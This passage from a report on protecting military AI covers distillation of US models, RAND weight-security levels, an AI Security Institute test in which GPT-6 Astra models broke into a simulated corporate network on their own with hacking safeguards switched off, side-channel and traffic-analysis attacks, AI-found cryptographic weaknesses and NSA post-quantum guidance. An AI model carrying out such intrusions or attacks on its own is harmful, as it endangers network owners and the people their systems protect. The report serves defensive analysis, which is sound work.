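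Several American companies support the charge that large-scale distillation took place. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024, and Google later documented attempts on Gemini. These companies compete with the accused, but they hold the records of who queried their models. The evidence for state involvement is weaker. The advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them.

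There is also disagreement about how much distillation achieves. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation. A company that depends on fresh outputs from a rival would fall behind once it lost access to them.

For military AI, the campaigns matter mostly because they show that determined organisations can query a model on this scale for years. They targeted commercial services whose models had not been trained on the Pentagon's classified data. A thief also could not use a stolen adapter with a distilled imitation of a closed model, because the adapter was made to correct the original model's weights and the imitation's weights are different.

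The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This would be risky in a military system, where the wrongly suspected user could be an analyst checking a target.

### Security levels and how far developers have come

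RAND's report also proposes five security levels, which are now commonly used to discuss the protection of weights. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
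| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outflow, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

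RAND stresses that the lists of measures are rough benchmarks rather than a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

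Two years later, SL5 was still a goal. The non-profit task force behind the draft standard of March 2026 wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though this doesn't commit their companies to anything. The draft concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, argues that companies have too little reason to pay for SL5 themselves, because each added layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public.

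Each developer's exact level below SL5 is harder to establish. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker prefaced a personal estimate by saying the real position was "not publicly stated anywhere", and mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That practice would not meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. The talk is undated and the speaker didn't say which companies did this, so the remark is weak evidence about any particular developer in late 2026.

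The scale also fits military systems imperfectly. A Top Secret network already has physical isolation and cleared staff, the protections commercial developers find hardest to provide. A model trained there may therefore start with better protection than its base model had at the company that made it. Nobody has yet published a detailed comparison, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the mapping between the Pentagon's IL6 and SL5 to a future version of their standard.

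Protecting the weights still leaves the methods and know-how behind a model open to theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to cover these, and points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. For example, a navy may need to keep secret that it trains its recogniser on a certain sonar frequency. Limiting how much data can leave its systems will not protect that secret, because a person can pass it on in a sentence.

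### AI agents as intruders

RAND's levels rest on the idea that the most sophisticated attacks need money, expertise and staff that only some organisations have. AI agents are starting to reduce the need for these resources. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulation of a company network without human help. The institute had reported only in April that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

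The new network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

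The test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A user of the public version couldn't simply repeat the result, and alert defenders might have caught an intruder during those 15 hours. Even so, if a real target took a hundred times as much computing, the bill would be about $17,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

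Safeguards also matter less once open models have similar skill, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the restrictions. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and later measurements showed a narrower gap. The institute warns that these findings can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' skill. If they do, with the same lag as in the 2025 tests, skill like GPT-6.2 Astra's would be freely available before the end of 2027.

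Classified networks are less exposed than the simulated company. An agent this capable runs on large servers, so it needs a connection to its target, and an isolated network has none unless an insider or a compromised device creates one. The companies that make the base models are more exposed because they serve customers over the internet. In 2024 RAND already thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Attackers with much smaller budgets may soon be able to make a serious attempt.

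## How classified communications could be decrypted

An enemy who steals a brigade's AI model can't decrypt recordings of the brigade's radio traffic with the model alone, because its weights play no part in the encryption. Even if the model could predict half the words in a message, that wouldn't help the enemy decrypt the rest. Designers of modern ciphers such as AES assume that an attacker already knows some messages and their encrypted forms, and the key stays safe even then.

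Breaking into an AI system threatens classified communications if the system holds decrypted messages or keys. Engineers have to decrypt radio traffic before they can fine-tune a model on it, so the training server may store years of messages in readable form. A drone carries the key for its radio link, and an AI agent that sends reports for a staff officer needs the officer's credentials.

An enemy who wants to read encrypted messages can steal the keys or the decrypted text, infer the content from patterns in the traffic, or break the encryption algorithm.

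### Stealing keys or decrypted text

One of the worst compromises of US military communications relied on stolen cipher settings rather than codebreaking. In late 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell the lists of daily settings for the Navy's cipher machines. Walker, later joined by his friend Jerry Whitworth, photographed such lists for most of the next 17 years. North Korea's capture of the intelligence ship USS Pueblo in January 1968 probably gave the Soviets working examples of the machines. A KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, later said that Walker's spy ring had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985, after his former wife reported him.

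Changing the keys every day didn't help, because Walker copied each new list. Public-key encryption that set up a new key for each session would have left him fewer keys to copy. Systems that rely on couriers to deliver symmetric keys have no public-key step for a quantum computer to break, but an insider could still copy the keys as Walker did. Decrypted traffic stored on a training server is even easier to exploit. The Soviets had to intercept the messages as well as buy the keys, but someone who copies the server's archive can read it immediately.

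Keys can also leak from the hardware that uses them. A chip's power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and neural networks are good at interpreting these variations. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a network that recovered an AES key from a single power measurement of a protected chip, where older methods needed millions. In a laboratory, other researchers extracted keys from radio emissions measured 25 metres away. These attacks exploit the hardware running an algorithm rather than its mathematics, so post-quantum algorithms are vulnerable too. An enemy that captures one drone can practise on its chips and then try the attack on other drones of the same type, if it can get close enough to measure them.

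### Inferring content from traffic patterns

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Even when the answer is encrypted, an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each packet, as with encrypted model updates. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested how much this reveals. They asked 28 commercial language models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two using only the encrypted traffic.

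The classifiers were nearly perfect for most of the models. Even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about the chosen topic, the attack could find 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on that topic for many models, without any false alarms. Padding the packets, grouping words together and adding dummy packets all weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Several providers have since added padding.

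The attack identifies a topic chosen in advance but does not recover the text. The attacker needs examples of the model's traffic to train on. These are easy to collect for a public chatbot and probably possible to collect for a military service built on the same commercial model, though an adapter or a document library would change the traffic somewhat. An enemy watching the link between a headquarters and its data centre might then notice that analysts had begun asking about a particular strait. Military link encryptors can prevent this by transmitting at a constant rate, even when the link is idle.

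### What a quantum computer could break

Breaking the algorithm gives an enemy the full text of recorded messages without access to either end of the link. The best-known threat of this kind is Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994. It finds the prime factors of a large number, and so breaks RSA, the oldest widely used public-key method. The steps are easy to follow for the number 15:

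1. Pick a smaller number, such as 7, and calculate its successive powers, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4.
2. Raise 7 to half the period. The result is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
3. Take the numbers just below and just above that remainder, 3 and 5, and find what each has in common with 15. Here they are its two factors.

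A 2,048-bit RSA key uses a number with 617 digits. When successive powers of another number are divided by it, the remainders can take so long to repeat that no ordinary computer would ever finish the cycle. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once, then apply an operation in which wrong answers for the cycle's length tend to cancel out. Measuring the result gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the length. A similar calculation breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method.

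Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer guess symmetric keys faster. A search through 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys takes about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, so Mothukuri and Parizi put the effective strength of AES-128 at 64 bits. That figure overstates the practical danger because the steps have to run one after another. At one step per microsecond, the search would take roughly half a million years. Splitting it among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take about 500 years. AES with a 256-bit key is far stronger. The quantum threat to communications is therefore mainly to the public-key step that sets up each session.

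Estimates of how large a quantum computer that step requires have fallen quickly. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which often make errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. In early 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, though its error correction requires connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build. In March 2026 Google's researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes.

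No existing quantum computer comes close to the size needed for decryption. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Another team has held 6,100 atoms in an array as qubits, but holding them is much easier than computing with them. Several manufacturers plan to have 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s. Mothukuri and Parizi calculate that, with current error correction, this would yield only 100 to 400 logical qubits, while Gidney's method needs about 1,400.

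In a 2024 survey, experts put the chance that a quantum computer will be able to break current public-key encryption by 2034 at 34 per cent, twice the figure from 2022. The respondents had not seen the estimates from 2025 and 2026, so they might give a higher figure now. But 34 per cent could also be too high, since builders of quantum computers have repeatedly missed their targets.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

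An enemy can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a way to decrypt it appears. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the vulnerable encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break that encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret.

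Suppose messages must stay secret for 25 years, which is when the US government normally declassifies records automatically. If migrating to new encryption takes 4 years and the old encryption is broken in year 12, messages sent just before the migration ends would need to stay secret until year 29, but anyone who had recorded them could decrypt them 17 years earlier.

| Message | Must stay secret until | Readable from | Years exposed |
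|---|---|---|---|
| Sent today | Year 25 | Year 12 | 13 |
| Sent in year 4, just before migration ends | Year 29 | Year 12 | 17 |
| A patrol's position, sent today | Next week | Year 12 | None |

Migrating faster would reduce the number of exposed messages, but it wouldn't protect any that an enemy has already recorded. An adapter trained on informants' reports is especially risky to send over a vulnerable link, because US rules allow the government to keep an informant's identity secret for 50 years or more. An enemy who decrypts the file after 12 years can spend the rest of that period trying to extract the reports.

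Even with the first machine able to break public-key encryption, the enemy would have to break each session's key separately. One machine could open about 50 sessions a year if each key took a week, or about 50,000 if each took ten minutes. The enemy would have to choose which sessions to decrypt, and a large file sent every month from a known depot to a fleet of drones would be an obvious choice.

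The extent of harvesting is mostly secret. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. The public evidence is circumstantial. In 2019, traffic for several European mobile networks passed through China Telecom for more than two hours, and in 2020 the Russian operator Rostelecom received traffic meant for Google, Amazon and other US companies for about an hour. Mothukuri and Parizi describe both incidents and acknowledge that configuration errors can cause such diversions. Still, recording radio and satellite links is cheap for a major state, so armed forces have good reason to assume it happens.

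### AI-assisted codebreaking in 2026

Mosca's *z* may not depend on quantum computers, because someone could find a better attack that runs on ordinary ones. Mothukuri and Parizi thought language models were unlikely to contribute, citing tests in which every model failed to decrypt properly implemented modern encryption. They attribute the failure to basic limits in how such models work. The best model in those tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The models were tested on decrypting messages, not on finding new weaknesses, and newer models have since found several such weaknesses.

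The September factoring records relied more on engineering than mathematics. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) describes how Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Their AI agents adapted existing software to run on otherwise idle graphics processors. Weis said many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

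By the standard formula for the running time of the best-known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. The records are therefore a concern for old equipment that still uses 1,024-bit keys, but they are little evidence about the security of current keys.

In July, researchers at Anthropic reported new mathematical attacks by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review in NIST's competition for post-quantum signatures. In their paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis show that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's keys reduces key recovery to a problem about half the size. The table gives the estimated work needed to recover a key before and after the attack, as reported by The Hacker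 News (2026).

| Version of HAWK | Previous estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

Attacking HAWK-256, the smallest version, now takes about 67 million times less computation, and the published code can recover freshly generated keys. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. One of the AI agents had rejected the central idea as unworkable before another got it to work.

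The other July attack was on a weakened form of AES-128. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin it has. Mythos improved the best attack on seven rounds. Earlier attacks stored a huge table of intermediate results and had to try 256 values of an unknown number when searching it. Mythos found a way to calculate table entries that don't depend on that number. The new entries take longer to compute, but the overall gain was still a factor of 200 to 800.

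The attack is still useless in practice. It builds on work that assumes an attacker can have 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages encrypted under the victim's key, which would take about a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. It also doesn't work against the full ten rounds of AES-128 or the fourteen of AES-256. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

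A less prominent result, an attack on the LEA cipher, may matter more for low-cost military sensors. LEA is an international standard for low-power devices and has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed about 2<sup>86</sup> operations, but Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 11 more rounds than this attack breaks, but far fewer people have studied LEA than AES.

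AI agents have also found mistakes in cryptographic schemes built on sound foundations. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had agents generate large numbers of possible attacks on published designs, most of which failed exact tests. The rest broke eight designs, including an electronic voting protocol and a scheme whose encrypted data an attacker could read from a single message. The designers had used hard mathematical problems in ways that exposed what they were meant to hide, so the attacks worked without solving those problems. An armed force that designs its own protocol for distributing model updates could make the same kind of mistake, even if it uses approved algorithms.

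### The lattice papers of 30 November

The result that attracted the most attention concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US government's main post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem resembles solving a set of school algebra equations with small errors added.

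Suppose the private key is the pair of numbers 3 and 5. The owner publishes the multipliers 4 and 7 with the total 48, which is one more than the true total, 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47. If the totals were exact, anyone with two such equations could solve for the key. No known method is fast enough to find the key when the totals contain errors, there are hundreds of unknowns, and each total is reduced to its remainder after division by 3,329.

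To save space, ML-KEM arranges its unknowns in *k* blocks of *n* numbers. Within a block, each row of multipliers is a shifted copy of the previous one with some signs changed, so the software needs to store only one row. Cryptographers call this arrangement a module lattice. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore the pattern in the rows.

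An unreleased version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Ignoring less important factors, its running time is

*n*<sup>poly(*k*) log *n*</sup>

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the number of blocks. If *k* stays fixed, the time grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. The table illustrates this with an invented exponential cost, 2<sup>*n*/4</sup>, chosen to match the simplest form of the new formula at *n* = 256.

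| *n* | Exponential, 2<sup>*n*/4</sup> | New kind of growth, *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>64</sup> |
| 512 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>81</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>100</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>1024</sup> | 2<sup>144</sup> |

All three versions of ML-KEM stay on the same row of this table because they keep *n* at 256. They gain strength by increasing *k*, the number of blocks, from 2 to 3 and then 4. Since *k* appears in the exponent, adding blocks makes the new attack much slower. If poly(*k*) were *k*<sup>3</sup>, for example, the attack at *n* = 256 would take 2<sup>512</sup> steps for two blocks, 2<sup>1728</sup> for three and 2<sup>4096</sup> for four.

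The attack would also take an enormous amount of computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, used AI models to optimise the attack before estimating how much work it would take. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, under assumptions that favour the attacker, even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard. The older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, estimated that the new algorithms need at least billions of logical qubits, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026). Breaking RSA by Gidney's method takes about 1,400 logical qubits.

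CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. This uncertainty matters more for military secrets than for most data, because messages recorded today may have to stay secret for 25 years while research continues. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run, but still considers the standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

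In 2022, researchers completely broke two candidates in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition, SIKE and Rainbow, using ordinary computers. Recovering a key at Rainbow's lowest security level took 53 hours on a laptop. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum attack on lattice problems in April 2024 but withdrew the claim after two other researchers found a bug in the ninth step. Unlike Chen's attack, the new one has held up to checking so far, but it is nowhere near being able to break a real key, which the 2022 attacks could do.

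Anthropic's researchers also looked for better attacks that run on ordinary computers and found none against any mainstream lattice system. They found no better quantum attack on lattices without the repeating pattern, and their other papers strengthened the theory behind these lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unpatterned systems, which are slower than the patterned ones, would resist quantum computers.

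### Attacks on ordinary computers

Other researchers have found attacks on patterned lattices that need no quantum computer. CIRG stresses in a footnote that these are separate from Anthropic's work. They build on an OpenAI model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the company announced on 26 October, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. The hypothesis held that when a computer must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of values. The disproof gives a method whose time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

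If someone can rewrite a lattice problem as such a puzzle without making it much bigger, the new method also works on the lattice problem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) works through such an attack on some patterned lattices. Cryptographer Nigel Smart credits the text to ChatGPT "with a lot of prompting" from him, and does not present the attack as practical. In late October, researchers in Bochum, Germany, posted a similar result for elliptic curves, according to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

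Using OpenAI's method directly would not save an attacker any computation on a puzzle that a computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the method's best version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables or conditions, far more than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) describes a different approach that also runs on ordinary computers and applies to the type of lattice that ML-KEM uses. Its running time is 2<sup>O(*n*/ln ln *n*)</sup>, where *n* here is the total number of unknowns and the O hides a constant factor. For the 512 unknowns of the smallest ML-KEM, ln ln *n* is about 1.8, and for a billion unknowns it is only about 3. A large enough constant would cancel this small saving, so the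 formula alone does not show that the algorithm beats existing attacks on real keys.

### Weaknesses that remain secret

The most worrying discoveries of 2026 may be unpublished. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, harmless to NIST's post-quantum standards and no immediate threat to the public. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or said whether the discoveries break or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography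 research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

The NSA wants operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common in web browsers, but leaves out larger ones. One cryptographer infers from this that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* reports that the security company Bitsight reads the list as a simple inventory that implies no such weakness. The cryptographer's guess is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence, and there was no public record of a practical break by 5 December.

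If he is right, an enemy may not need a quantum computer to decrypt recorded traffic protected only by those curves. Mosca's *z* would then depend on how soon a hostile state's researchers, or their AI models, find the same weakness and how much computing the attack takes. The two companies warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The NSA still allows a larger curve, P-384, during the transition, so classified traffic that uses it may be safer than ordinary internet traffic. Contractors and commercial AI suppliers are more likely to use the 256-bit curves, and an enemy may already have recorded the model files and maintenance data they exchange.

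## Post-quantum encryption for stored data and communications

Armed forces can protect most future traffic from later decryption by replacing the public-key step that sets up each session. For US national security systems, the replacements come from CNSA 2.0, a list of algorithms that the NSA first published in 2022 for commercial equipment at every classification level. The NSA also designs algorithms for some military equipment but keeps most details about them secret.

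| Algorithm | Version required | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 256-bit keys | Encrypting files, disks and traffic |
| SHA | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Computing the fingerprints of files |
| ML-KEM | ML-KEM-1024 | Agreeing on a key |
| ML-DSA | ML-DSA-87 | Signatures for general use |
| LMS or XMSS | Any version in NIST's standard | Signing firmware and other software |

AES-256 and SHA-384 were already on the NSA's previous list, so the migration mainly changes the public-key methods. ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 are the largest versions of their standards, which fits CIRG's November advice to choose the highest security level an application can support. But all key agreement and general signatures under CNSA 2.0 now depend on lattices. Civilian agencies have one more option for signatures, SLH-DSA, which CNSA 2.0 leaves out. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026),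 a memo from the White House budget office, lists it as a fallback that doesn't rely on lattices, though its signatures run to tens of kilobytes.

LMS and XMSS don't use lattices either. They rely on a hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose a depot wants to sign a number from 0 to 15. It picks two secret random values, A and B, hashes each one 15 times, and publishes the two results. To sign the number 9, it releases A hashed 9 times and B hashed 6 times. A drone hashes the first value 6 more times and the second 9 more times, then checks that they match the published results. A forger who wants to sign 10 can hash the first value once more, but would also need B hashed only 5 times, which would require reversing the hash function.

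Each pair of secret values can safely sign only once. If the depot also used the same pair to sign 3, it would release A hashed 3 times and B hashed 12 times, and a forger could then sign any number from 3 to 9. Real schemes group thousands or millions of one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer must track which ones it has used. Restoring an old backup could cause the signer to reuse a key, so NIST requires signing hardware that never exports its private keys. These constraints are manageable for firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device), because a manufacturer signs it rarely and in one place.

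### Encrypting one model file

Suppose the depot is sending a new 200 MB adapter to 30 drones. Each drone has its own ML-KEM-1024 key pair, and the depot holds a list of the public keys.

1. The depot's software generates a random 256-bit file key and encrypts the adapter with AES-256, in a mode that exposes any later alteration.
2. For each drone, the software runs ML-KEM with that drone's public key. This produces a 256-bit shared secret and a 1,568-byte capsule from which only that drone can recover the secret.
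3. It encrypts the file key with the shared secret, which takes 40 bytes.
4. It sends the encrypted adapter to the whole fleet, along with a capsule and an encrypted file key for each drone.
5. Each drone uses its private key to recover the shared secret, decrypts the file key and then decrypts the adapter.

The capsules and encrypted file keys for all 30 drones add only about 48 KB. The depot must also sign the package, because anyone with a drone's public key could encrypt a false adapter for it.

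The lattice example from the previous section shows how a capsule can hide a secret. The private key was 3 and 5, and the owner published the multipliers 4 and 7 with a total of 48. Suppose the owner also publishes 2 and 9 with a total of 52. Both totals are deliberately one too high. To send the bit 1, the depot adds the two lines to get 6, 16 and 100, then adds 50 to the total and sends 6, 16 and 150. To send a 0, it leaves the total at 100. The drone calculates 6 × 3 + 16 × 5 = 98 and subtracts that from the total it received. Here the result is 52, which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. A result of 2 would have meant 0. The deliberate errors protect the private key but are too small to change the bit the drone recovers. ML-KEM-1024 hides 256 bits at once and has 1,024 unknowns.

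Losing a key can mean that an enemy obtains it or that nobody has it any more.

| Key | Who holds it | If an enemy obtains it | If nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File key | The depot during encryption, then each drone | The enemy can read that release | The depot encrypts the original file again |
| Drone's private key | That drone only | The enemy can read every release sent to that drone, including recorded ones | The drone can't open releases until technicians give it a new key pair |
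| Key to the training archive | A key store on shore, with a guarded backup | The enemy can read any stolen copy of the archive | The archive is unreadable for good |
| Signing key | Signing hardware at the depot | The enemy can forge releases | The depot can't issue releases until the fleet accepts a new key |

Separate key pairs limit the damage from a capture. Once the depot knows a drone is missing, it stops encrypting releases for that drone's key, and the other 29 keep receiving updates. A single fleet-wide key would be simpler, but one captured drone would then expose every drone's updates. Even with separate keys, if the captured drone has used the same key for years, an enemy who recorded earlier releases can decrypt them and compare the versions. The drone can prevent this by generating a new key pair for each release and erasing the old private key.

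Stored data is easier to protect than data on a radio link. An archive encrypted with AES-256 doesn't need re-encrypting, whatever its size. If the archive's AES key is protected with RSA, engineers only have to re-encrypt that 32-byte key using ML-KEM. This won't help if a thief has already copied the archive and the RSA-protected key.

### The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the migration immediately. The advisory sets out six actions, according to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*:

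1. Make an inventory of where systems use cryptography.
2. Move services to TLS 1.3, the current protocol for encrypted internet connections, with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities, which vouch for the owners of public keys.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Upgrade software and firmware so that they can run post-quantum algorithms.
6. Sort out which systems can't be upgraded, and monitor networks for weak cryptography that remains.

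For the mine-hunting fleet, the inventory would have to cover the radio link, the drives that crews carry ashore, the signed database of recordings, the training software, and the keys that sign each release. Most organisations are probably far from completing the move to post-quantum encryption. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95 per cent of the custom
certificates his company sees still use 2,048-bit RSA, and that none are post-quantum.

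In slides from March, the NSA's Stanger (2026) notes that TLS 1.3 makes it harder for an organisation to monitor its own traffic. Keeping fixed keys so that monitors can decrypt the traffic enlarges the attack surface. A network owner who wants to look for stolen model weights in outgoing traffic may therefore have to inspect it before encryption.

The NSA's strongest warning is about equipment that can't be upgraded. Many devices check their firmware using a hardware root of trust, a public key fixed permanently in a chip at the factory. A software update can't change this key. If it is an RSA key, an enemy with a quantum computer could work out the matching private key and sign malicious firmware, which the device would accept as genuine. On a drone, that firmware could copy each AI model as the drone decrypts it, however strong the encryption on the radio link. The NSA wants buyers to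 specify quantum-resistant firmware signatures from the start and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

Matishak and Martin report that the guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, for systems that can't move yet. This would help against a better attack run on ordinary computers, but it would do almost nothing for messages that an enemy is storing to decrypt with a quantum computer, since breaking the longer key takes only a somewhat larger quantum computer.

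In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This wording doesn't exclude a threat that is narrow or a few years away. A narrow threat could still matter to armed forces, because a hostile state might spend heavily to read the messages on a single valuable link.

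Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Keenan Skelly, the head of Divergent Labs, told gHale that the recommended algorithms were the same as before and only the urgency was new. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, suspected that the NSA and some large companies had seen findings that others hadn't. Both could be right, since the NSA would also urge a faster move to the same algorithms if it knew of a serious weakness in the ones they replace.

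### American and British deadlines

A policy that the NSA (2026) summarised in October requires new commercial national security systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the rule as requiring new purchases to use these algorithms. Requiring support is weaker than requiring use, because a radio that supports ML-KEM can keep using elliptic curves until somebody changes its settings.

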